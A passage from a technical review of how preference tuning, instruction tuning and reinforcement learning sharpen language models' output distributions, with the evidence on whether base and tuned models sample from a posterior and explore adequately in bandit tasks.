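where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response does its job, the base model's log-probability stands in for typicality, and $w$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{w}{\beta} .$$

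Among equally good responses, any positive $w$ therefore raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. This is sharpening in the strict sense, and it has the same form as lowering the temperature over whole responses. If the reference model gives two single-word answers their Thompson probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7, an exponent of $\gamma=5$ reduces B's probability from 1/7 to 1/7,777.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then measured each response's likelihood under two base models. The more likely response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $w$ were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing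 the difference in likelihood by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47. Across all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, the estimates of $w$ were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

However, the more likely of two equally correct responses may also be clearer or better organised, so rating it as more helpful isn't necessarily a bias. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five smaller base models, and the preferred response was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

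The estimates also don't translate directly into an exponent. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives $\gamma=6.7$ for $w=0.57$, which would make almost any agent greedy. But Zhang and colleagues fitted $w$ to the *average* log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the *total* for the response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total, which gives only $\gamma=1.03$. For a one-word answer the average and the total coincide, but nobody has shown that a weight estimated from ratings of long answers applies to a single word such as "blue". The evidence supports a bias in the predicted direction but doesn't establish the size of the exponent.

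More ratings would not solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a reward model that estimates the raters' preferences perfectly reproduces their taste for conventional text.

### Instruction tuning on narrow data

Preference tuning usually follows instruction tuning, which can narrow a model's output in a different way. Instruction tuning trains the model to match the frequencies in its example responses, so the model learns to be greedy if those responses all recommend the arm with the best average. Training on a Thompson sampler's choices would instead teach the model to randomise as the sampler does.

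A small dataset can also reduce diversity. If a model sees only one example response per prompt and makes several passes over the data, it can memorise that response and underrate the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues list this overfitting and rigid chat formats among the causes of diversity loss before preference tuning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that outputs can be either less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further fine-tuning on suitable data can correct either error. Whether outputs narrow at this stage therefore depends mainly on what the examples contain.

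### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers of reasoning models also train them with a program that checks the final answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This training has no raters and so no typicality bias, but entropy often still falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a larger fall accompanies poorer calibration, meaning a worse match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right.

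Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between a model's performance $R$ and its entropy $H$ during such training:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the training run. Performance rises as entropy falls, and it reaches a ceiling of $b-a$ when no entropy is left. A nearly deterministic model seldom produces an answer that differs from its usual one, so it has little left to learn from.

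Entropy falls when training reinforces answers the model already favours. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2. If the first is right and an update raises its probability to 0.9, entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits. If the second is right and its probability rises to 0.3, entropy rises to 0.88 bits. Cui and colleagues relate the change in entropy to the covariance between an answer's probability and its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). They found that this covariance, which lowers entropy when positive, stayed mostly positive throughout training, as one would expect of a model that already tends to favour correct answers.

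Later work suggests a weaker link between entropy and performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the methods' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, against 77.2% for the best method. Entropy also depends on the details of the algorithm. Standard algorithms clip each update, limiting how far it can raise or lower a probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the limit on increases reduces entropy and the limit on decreases raises it, even when the rewards are random.

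Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cause lies deeper, in the decision to maximise expected reward at all. They consider a model that chooses among outcomes with softmax probabilities $p_i$ and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. If $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j .$$

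The update weights each outcome's advantage by the probability that the model already chooses it. Suppose two equally good outcomes have reward 1 and probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad one has reward 0 and probability 0.2. Both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2, but the difference between their weighted advantages is $0.10-0.06=0.04$, so the more common one becomes more likely relative to the other.

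Sinha and colleagues overstate the collapse when they conclude that it is inevitable and exponentially fast, even between outcomes with equal rewards. If all outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and training doesn't change their probabilities. In the three-outcome example, the advantages shrink as the bad outcome disappears. The leading outcome still takes over in the end, but its odds over the other good outcome eventually grow only as the square root of training time. With a KL penalty, at the optimum derived above, two equally rewarded responses keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty opposes the collapse, and say it needs careful tuning.

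In a grid-world experiment with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, put most of its probability on a single region, even though the training objective included an entropy bonus.

### Why scoring single responses does not teach a mixture

Suppose an agent ought to pick an arm 20% of the time. A rater who reads "press the blue button" can't tell whether the model would press it in one run out of five or in every run. The same is true of a program that checks answers. Both score one response at a time, and the expected score is the average

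$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a) .$$

A mixture of two arms never has a higher average score than the better arm. If the arms score equally, all mixtures do equally well, so there is no reason to pick one arm 20% of the time rather than never or always. With a KL penalty, the optimum is a mixture, but the reference model and the raters' preferences determine its proportions. Slocum and colleagues show that tuning with a much larger entropy bonus can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly. Even then, the model would pick an arm 20% of the time because 20% of raters favoured it.

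A reward for the right answer can even penalise posterior sampling. Return to the record on which arm A is best with probability 6/7 and B with probability 1/7, and suppose that training presents this record many times and gives a reward of 1 for naming the arm that really is best. A model that always says "A" earns $6/7\approx0.86$ on average. A model that samples from the posterior earns

$$\left(\tfrac67\right)^2+\left(\tfrac17\right)^2=\tfrac{37}{49}\approx0.76 .$$

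Lee and colleagues used the same kind of label with a prediction loss, which is lowest on average when the model gives A a probability of exactly 6/7. The same records and labels therefore produce a Thompson sampler under this loss and a greedy agent under the other objective.

Training could instead maximise the total reward over a whole bandit run. This would encourage exploration, because an early pull of B can improve later choices. But this objective wouldn't require random choices either. For a known prior over environments, some deterministic rule does at least as well as any randomised one, so a model could learn to explore as UCB does, without sampling from a posterior.

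### What RLHF infers as Bayesian inference

The optimum of RLHF has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a likelihood and then normalised. Korbak and colleagues take this literally. They shift the rewards so that none is above zero and treat $\exp(r(y))$ as the probability that response $y$ counts as optimal. Conditioning the reference model on that event gives

$$p(y\mid\text{optimal})=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y))}{Z} ,$$

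which is $\pi^*$ with $\beta=1$, and other values of $\beta$ only rescale the reward. Since $J(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)$, training searches for the network that comes closest to this posterior. Statisticians call this method variational inference.

A perfectly tuned model therefore does sample from a posterior, but not from the one that Thompson sampling needs.

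| | RLHF | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Which responses are good | Which hypothesis about the arms is true |
| Prior | The reference model's probabilities for responses | Beliefs about the arms before any pull |
| Evidence | The reward model's scores | The pulls and rewards so far |
| Time of the update | Once, during training | After every pull |

The two posteriors could agree only in a special case. If the reference model chose each arm with its posterior probability of being best, tuning would preserve those probabilities only if $\exp(r/\beta)$ had the same average over the texts leading to each arm, for every possible record. Any reward that generally favors the arm with the better record violates this condition.

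The tuned model may still respond to evidence. In the earlier example, a success on arm B raises B's probability under Thompson sampling from 1/7 to 2/7. If raters prefer "A" by 60 to 40 both before and after that success, a model tuned at $\beta=0.1$ raises its probability of choosing B from 1/347 to 1/145. B's odds rise by a factor of 2.4 in both cases, but the tuned model still almost never chooses B.

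## Whether models sample from a posterior before tuning, and what tuning changes

Preference tuning can remove posterior sampling only if the model sampled from a posterior before tuning. Training on text doesn't guarantee that it did, and Lee and colleagues assume posterior sampling in their regret bound. Anyone with access to a network's action probabilities can check them against two conditions that every posterior sampler meets, though nobody can read a posterior directly from the network's weights.

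### Two conditions for posterior sampling

One condition is that irrelevant details of the record don't affect the action probabilities. If the success rates are fixed, the posterior in a Bernoulli bandit depends only on how often each arm has succeeded and failed. In the earlier example with arms A and B, Thompson sampling picks B with probability 1/7 whether B's one failure came first or last. With Gaussian rewards of known variance, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm matter, so changing individual rewards without changing either must leave the action probabilities unchanged.

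The order of results should not matter to a Bayesian agent that assumes the rates are fixed, but a Bayesian agent that allows for rates that change over time should give recent results more weight.

The other condition, the martingale property, is that the agent's probabilities must not drift on average when it continues its own data. Suppose the agent predicts the next few pulls and rewards, adds them to the record as if they had happened, and recomputes its action probabilities. The invented results contain no new information. They may raise or lower a probability in any one continuation, but the average over continuations has to stay put:

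$$E\left[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\right]=\pi(a\mid D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the record of $n$ real pulls and the agent's own predictions supply the next $m$.

In the example, the agent expects a pull of B to succeed with probability 1/3. A success would raise B's chance of being picked to 2/7 and a failure would lower it to 1/14. The average is

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac27+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac1{14}=\tfrac17 ,$$

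which is where it started.

An agent that squares and rescales these probabilities still ignores the order of its observations, so a test of order alone would miss pure sharpening. But the agent violates the martingale property. Its probability of picking B is 2.7% now, and after one imagined pull of B it would be 13.8% if the pull succeeded and 0.6% if it failed. The expected probability after the pull is 5.0%, when it should still be 2.7%.

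Even an agent that meets both conditions may not be doing Thompson sampling. The payout simulator described earlier draws one payout per arm and picks the arm with the higher draw. It meets both conditions but has linear regret.

### Small transformers trained for bandits

Chen and colleagues tested both conditions on three small transformers. One follows Lee and colleagues' design and learns to predict the best arm from a record of pulls. It doesn't predict rewards, so it can't continue its own data, and Chen and colleagues built two variants that can. The first variant predicts the best arm and its reward. The second, the imitator, learns to predict the next pull and reward in runs of an expert algorithm such as Thompson sampling.

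To test the first condition, they drew 5,000 environments, each with a record of pulls, and compared the network's action probabilities before and after sorting the record by reward. Except in the Bernoulli case, they also replaced each arm's rewards with different ones that had the same average. To test the martingale property, they fixed a starting record and had the network continue it 5,000 times. In each case, they tested at the 5% significance level whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero.

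The original design failed all 56 tests of the first condition, across Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits (in a linear bandit, the arms' average rewards depend on shared unknown parameters). Both variants also failed every test of this condition. The variant that predicts the best arm and its reward failed every martingale test, while the imitator passed only two, both on Bernoulli bandits, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

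Sensitivity to order wasn't the main cause of these failures. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the two networks that predict the best arm so that order couldn't affect them, but both still failed the reward-replacement tests, and the one that could continue its own data still failed the martingale tests.

Yet the imitator's regret in Gaussian bandits closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Low regret is therefore no proof of posterior sampling.

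It is harder to tell how far the networks were from a posterior. With 5,000 comparisons, the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the changes divided by about 71. If sorting typically moves an arm's probability up or down by 0.02, an average shift of 0.0006 is enough for rejection. Many of the p-values were below $10^{-300}$, which rules out chance, but an average shift of about 0.01 would produce them in this example. An error of that size may hardly matter over the 500 rounds of these experiments, but it could cause linear regret if it never shrank.

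Other work suggests that transformers can come close to Bayesian prediction. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra as evidence that a trained sequence model can approximate exact posterior predictions in controlled tasks. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects rule out an exact match, but argues that a model's total prediction loss over a sequence can still be close to that of a Bayesian.

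Chen and colleagues' networks had no preference tuning, so it can't have caused their failures. The networks also weren't trained on ordinary text, so the results don't directly apply to language models.

### Language models continuing their own data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether language models satisfy the martingale property. Its motivating example is a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company could ask a model to invent the other 50 outcomes many times and see how the trial tends to end. If the invented outcomes shift the expected result, the model has added information that the real results don't contain.

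In their simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 binary outcomes with a success rate of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They compared the averages and correlations in these continuations with those of a Bayesian model that starts from a uniform prior. Over 25 outcomes, most language models stayed mostly within the range expected of the Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 outcomes, more of them drifted outside it. With Gaussian numbers, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior, even on short continuations.

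Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate in long continuations. A model that makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step makes at least one in 22% of continuations of 25 outcomes and 63% of continuations of 100. The drift over long continuations is therefore weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian updating than the failures on short ones.

They also measured whether uncertainty shrinks properly as data accumulate, which matters more for exploration. They used the spread of success rates across a model's continuations as a proxy for the width of its posterior. This spread shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, but too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given few outcomes.

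GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the instruction-tuned models in this group. On the binary outcomes, GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-3, and GPT-4 did worse still. Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. The comparison can't establish this, because the three models differ in many other ways and the untuned Llama-2-7B also had problems.

### Coin flips in base and tuned models

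Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested several base models and their instruction-tuned versions, measuring the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" after prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". With no earlier results in the prompt, every model assigned a higher probability to heads than to tails.

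Base models typically gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated for the coin. The tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance of heads was 0% or 100%. Including the results of actual flips in the prompt worked better than describing the bias. Three flips brought the probabilities of both the base and tuned Llama-3.1-8B much closer to the coin's true bias, but they still didn't match it after 100.

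Gupta and colleagues tested how the models weighed old against new evidence by using a sequence of coin flips whose chance of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. They fitted a Bayesian updater that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by $\gamma$ at each new flip. At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the total weight of the evidence never exceeds that of $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips.

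| Model | Base: fitted $\gamma$ | Base: equivalent flips | Tuned: fitted $\gamma$ | Tuned: equivalent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but even the base Llama model has an effective memory of only about eight flips. A bandit agent with so short a memory could hardly determine which of two similar arms is better. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that tuned models generally have shorter memories, which is true of two of these three pairs but not of Mistral. Some discounting was reasonable because the coin did change, so the fitted values may overstate how much these models would discount earlier flips of a coin that did not change.

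The coin study also doesn't measure the spread of a model's belief, which Thompson sampling depends on because it draws from the whole distribution. The next-flip probability gives only the mean. An agent would put heads at 0.5 if it were certain the coin is fair, or if it thought the coin always lands the same way but didn't know which. Falck and colleagues' continuations do reveal the spread, and some of the models got it wrong.

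### Randomising on request

An agent could have a perfect posterior and still fail to sample from it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested sampling in Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base models with Meta's tuned version, Llama-Instruct, and with versions tuned using the public Tulu 3 recipe, taken after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning.

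The tuned models strongly favoured 7 when asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. Their answer distributions were roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base model's, or more. The base model's answers weren't uniform either, and 7 was also its most common answer, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the totals became more even, but the tuned models did this by avoiding repeats. Their most common sequence had no repeats, which is true of only 0.15% of truly random sequences. The base model repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance. A bandit agent also sees its earlier choices, so a habit of spreading them evenly could look like exploration without depending on uncertainty.

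West and Potts then had the models play two games in which the best strategy is to choose uniformly at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent saw the model's move probabilities and countered the most likely move. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the most likely of seven hiding places. Each score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| | Uniform play | Base | Tulu, instruction tuning | Tulu, DPO | Tulu, full recipe | Llama-Instruct |
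|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −40.1 | −36.9 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 71.4 | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −55.2 | −13.0 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every row. Each Tulu stage starts from the one before, which helps separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning. Instruction tuning caused a good part of the loss. In hide and seek, it accounted for more than half of the total drop at both model sizes (52 of 89 points and 45 of 85). In rock-paper-scissors, it accounted for a third or less, and DPO caused the largest drop.

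In rock-paper-scissors, the base models gave their most likely move a probability of about one half, where the ideal is one third. The 70B Llama-Instruct sometimes gave one move a probability close to 1. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models did not consistently show this pattern.

Tuning may not remove a model's knowledge of the right proportions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the base model already has this knowledge, which shows when a model writes out a list of 20 draws. The tuned model keeps it, but its single draws don't follow the distribution.

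### Updating on new examples

Posterior sampling also requires a model to revise its probabilities as results come in. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that require such revision. In one task, the model sees several of a person's survey answers and predicts the next. It can't have learned this person's views in training, so it has to start from a broad prior and narrow it using the answers.

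Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. It harmed the models' probabilities more than their guesses. Prediction loss got worse in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, while for Llama it got worse in 11 and better in 3. On eight ordinary benchmarks, where the examples mainly help a model recall something it already knows, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So tuned models can still learn from a prompt in general, but they are worse at using it to override a strong prior.

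In the number game, where people judge whether a number belongs to a hidden set, tuning made Gemma's probabilities much worse even though its guesses became slightly more accurate. Its accuracy in predicting a person's yes-or-no judgements rose from 64.3% to 65.6%, but its loss rose from 0.71 to 1.80. Giving each answer a probability of one half every time would produce a loss of 0.69, so even the base model's probabilities were no better than a coin toss by this measure. The worse probabilities would harm an agent that explores by sampling, but not one that acts on its best guess.

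Sorensen and colleagues also gave the models a description, without examples, and measured how well the probabilities of the valid answers matched a target distribution. They report that tuning made the match worse on every task, but their results contain one exception. On random draws from an urn, the task closest to sampling in stated proportions, the tuned Llama matched the target better than its base model did, with a divergence of 0.086 against 0.124. Gemma's divergence on this task rose from 0.071 to 0.185, and Qwen's from 0.059 to 0.198.

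These figures somewhat overstate how well the base models do, because Sorensen and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1, while base models put only about half their probability on valid answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about distributions in real populations, found that tuned models did as well as their base versions or better in every model family, though all of them did poorly.

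### Calibration before and after tuning

A posterior sampler with the right prior is calibrated, meaning that arms it gives a 20% probability of being best are best 20% of the time. But a calibrated model isn't necessarily a posterior sampler, since one that ignored the record and gave every arm equal probability could also be calibrated.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the pre-trained GPT-4's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right. The match was much worse after post-training, which included RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this decline as the general pattern. It adds that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than as a user's. That could matter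 for a bandit agent whose prompt lists its earlier choices.

Sorensen and colleagues found less uniform results when they measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on five datasets. Tuning widened the gap on all five for Gemma and Qwen, in one case from 4 to 27 percentage points, but narrowed it on four of the five for Llama. Meta tuned Llama with DPO, so preference tuning doesn't have to worsen calibration, at least on tasks like these.

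### How much of the departure tuning adds

The evidence suggests that models do not sample from an exact posterior, even before preference tuning. Base models favour heads when simulating coin flips, discount old evidence and ignore stated odds. Networks trained for bandit problems also fail the formal tests of posterior sampling.

How much tuning worsens performance depends on the task. In hide and seek, the 70B base model scored 20 points below uniform play and Llama-Instruct scored 109 below, so about a fifth of the shortfall was there before tuning. In rock-paper-scissors at 8B, the share was nearly three fifths. Across Sorensen and colleagues' distribution-matching tasks, the average divergence from the target was 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for tuned ones, so a little over a third of the divergence was there before tuning. None of these tasks is a bandit, and the Llama exceptions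 show that tuning can also reduce the gap.

The errors also affect exploration differently. A base model that picks its most probable move half the time still tries the others often, so a bandit agent with similar errors would keep collecting data. A tuned model that puts almost all its probability on one move would get stuck on one option, as a greedy agent does. The tuned model's error is likely to lose more reward over a few hundred rounds, even where the two errors are similar on a measure of distance. Over a very long run, the base model's constant noise would lose more.

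### Training the distribution back

Sorensen and colleagues also propose a remedy called spectrum tuning. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including survey responses, random numbers and judgements under uncertainty. Each training sequence describes one task and then lists outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. To do this well, it has to start from the distribution that the description implies and update it after each output. Shuffling the outputs also teaches the model that their order carries no information, which is the first condition for posterior sampling.

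The table compares the three kinds of model on calibration in a flight-choice task and on the urn draws. Lower is better in both.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Gemma | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.011 |
| Calibration error, Qwen | 0.035 | 0.228 | 0.038 |
| Calibration error, Llama | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| Urn divergence, Gemma | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
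| Urn divergence, Qwen | 0.059 | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Urn divergence, Llama | 0.124 | 0.086 | 0.032 |

On datasets not seen in training, spectrum-tuned models matched the target distribution better than the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one. However, on ordinary benchmarks they generally do worse than instruction-tuned models and about as well as the base models.

Spectrum tuning normally starts from the base model. When Sorensen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned model instead, the average divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, matching the result from the base model. About 39,000 training sequences were enough to undo whatever instruction tuning had done to these distributions. The experiment can't show whether the model had retained the old distribution or learned it again.

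Other training aimed at probabilities has had similar success. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), tuning with a loss that penalises inconsistency greatly reduced martingale violations. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that further fine-tuning improved the calibration of models trained with DPO.

The training signal also matters. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) trained language models to recommend flights. Those trained on the outputs of an exact Bayesian model came close to Bayesian behaviour, while those trained on the true answers fell short. True answers are enough in theory, because the posterior minimises prediction loss. But each true answer gives only one option, whereas a Bayesian model's output can also show how uncertain the choice was.

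## How tuned models explore in bandit tasks, and whether tuning is the cause

If preference tuning makes a model put almost all its probability on one next token, an agent built on that model should explore too little. Bandit experiments mostly find weak exploration. But almost all of them use models that had already been tuned, and several run at temperature 0, where the model doesn't sample at all. It's therefore hard to tell from these experiments whether tuning is the cause.

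### GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

Most later work builds on the experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They varied the prompt in five ways:

- The story was about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements.
- The wording was neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history was a full list of rounds or a summary with each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
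- The model named one arm, or gave a probability for each arm and left the draw to the program.
- The model answered at once or reasoned first.

They used temperatures 0 and 1, but only 0 when prompting for probabilities, so that the program's draw was the only source of randomness.

The table shows GPT-4's results on the five-armed bandit described earlier, where the reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The "basic prompt" uses buttons, neutral wording and a full list, and asks for an immediate answer. Each GPT-4 configuration ran ten times for 100 rounds, at temperature 0 unless the table gives another value. Suffix failures are counted from the halfway point. A greedy round is one in which the agent picks an arm with the highest average so far.

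| Agent | Suffix failures | Greedy rounds | Pulls of the least-used arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 5.6 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 3.6 |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.6 |
| Basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 46% | 0.8 |
| Basic prompt plus hint | 70% | 59% | 1.0 |
| Basic prompt plus reasoning | 50% | 78% | 1.8 |
| Basic prompt plus summary | 60% | 99% | 1.4 |
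| Basic prompt, asking for probabilities | 0% | 45% | 8.2 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, asking for probabilities | 0% | 49% | 9.8 |
| Hint, summary, reasoning and a reminder to reason | 0% | 69% | 6.6 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm about as often as the greedy algorithm. In some runs GPT-4 picked the best arm almost every time, and in others hardly ever. In a longer test of 20 runs with 500 rounds each, more than 60% had a suffix failure, and GPT-4 earned clearly less than UCB or Thompson sampling. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. On an easier bandit, with four arms and reward probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, most GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures, although they chose greedily in most rounds.

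Only the configuration in the last row explored well on the harder bandit. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the instruction to reason appeared only at the start of the prompt, so this configuration repeated it at the end. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds, one run had a suffix failure. The agent switched between arms much as Thompson sampling does, but it ran at temperature 0, so token sampling did not contribute to its success.

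With the two prompts that asked for probabilities, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way. It never abandoned the best arm but kept spreading its pulls too evenly. In longer runs of 200 rounds, the least-used arm's share of pulls did not fall over time, whereas it does under UCB and Thompson sampling, and rewards stayed well below those of both algorithms. The probabilities GPT-4 wrote were too flat to produce Thompson sampling. A program drew from them, so the problem was not merely that GPT-4 formed the right posterior and failed to sample from it.

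### Greedy or merely stuck

The table shows that GPT-4 with the basic prompt wasn't greedy, though its high rate of suffix failures might suggest it was. It picked an arm with the best average in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling did. In individual runs, it stayed with one arm for long stretches, whether or not that arm had the best average.

The runs at temperature 1 are the most informative about sharpening, because GPT-4 named an arm directly and so sampled from its own action distribution. It had suffix failures in four of ten runs. A Thompson sampler that has a suffix failure in 1% of runs would have about a two-in-a-million chance of four or more failures in ten runs. GPT-4 also pulled the least-used arm less than once per run on average, so its distribution must have been far more concentrated than a posterior would be at this stage.

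GPT-4's choices don't look like samples from a sharpened posterior either. Raising Thompson sampling's probabilities to a power shifts choices towards the arm most likely to be best, which is usually the one with the highest average. That should raise the share of greedy rounds well above 62%, but GPT-4's share was 46%. Its distribution was sharp, but in about half the rounds it favoured an arm that didn't have the highest average.

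When the summary replaced the list, the same model was almost always greedy, picking the best-looking arm in 99% of rounds, and it had a suffix failure in six runs out of ten. At temperature 0, only the model's ranking of the arms affects its choice. Sharpening a model by raising its token probabilities to a power doesn't change which token is most likely, so the model writes the same text at temperature 0 as it did before. Tuning can therefore cause greedy choices at temperature 0 only by changing which arm ranks first.

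Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to diagnose greediness from single rounds. They gave GPT-3.5 a set of 50 records, each 30 rounds long, and asked it for the next arm. When the prompt summarized the rounds and used neutral wording, GPT-3.5 picked a best-looking arm for 82% to 94% of the records, depending on which algorithm had produced them. When the prompt listed every round and included the hint, it did so for only 18% to 22%, about what a random choice among five arms would give. UCB picked a best-looking arm for 55% to 84% of the same records, so it's hard to tell from single rounds whether an agent is too greedy.

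### Newer models choosing between two peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In each round, the agent gives an arithmetic question to one of two peer agents. Peer A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and peer B with probability 0.5. The prompt gives each peer's past performance and how many questions it has received.

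In 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to settle on either A or B within the first few rounds and send that peer nearly every question. Sometimes they settled on the worse peer. UCB usually came to favour A.

The models explored weakly because they stopped testing one of the peers after a few rounds, when the record contained almost no information about which was better. Ending up with the wrong peer isn't a failure in itself here. An agent that split its questions evenly would see A ahead by 0.10 on average after 50 rounds, with a standard error of 0.14, so B would look better about a quarter of the time. Choosing B also loses at most five correct answers over the whole run.

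The failure persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is evidence against the idea that greater capability alone fixes it. Choi and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of current agents. But all three models they tested are tuned assistants, so the test can't distinguish a limitation of language models in general from an effect of tuning. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.

### Base and tuned versions of the same model

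To test whether tuning is the cause, researchers would need to run a base model and its tuned version on the same bandit with the same prompt. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) came closest to this. It ran seven experiments from cognitive psychology on 35 language models, including Llama-2-70B and its chat version, which Meta tuned with RLHF.

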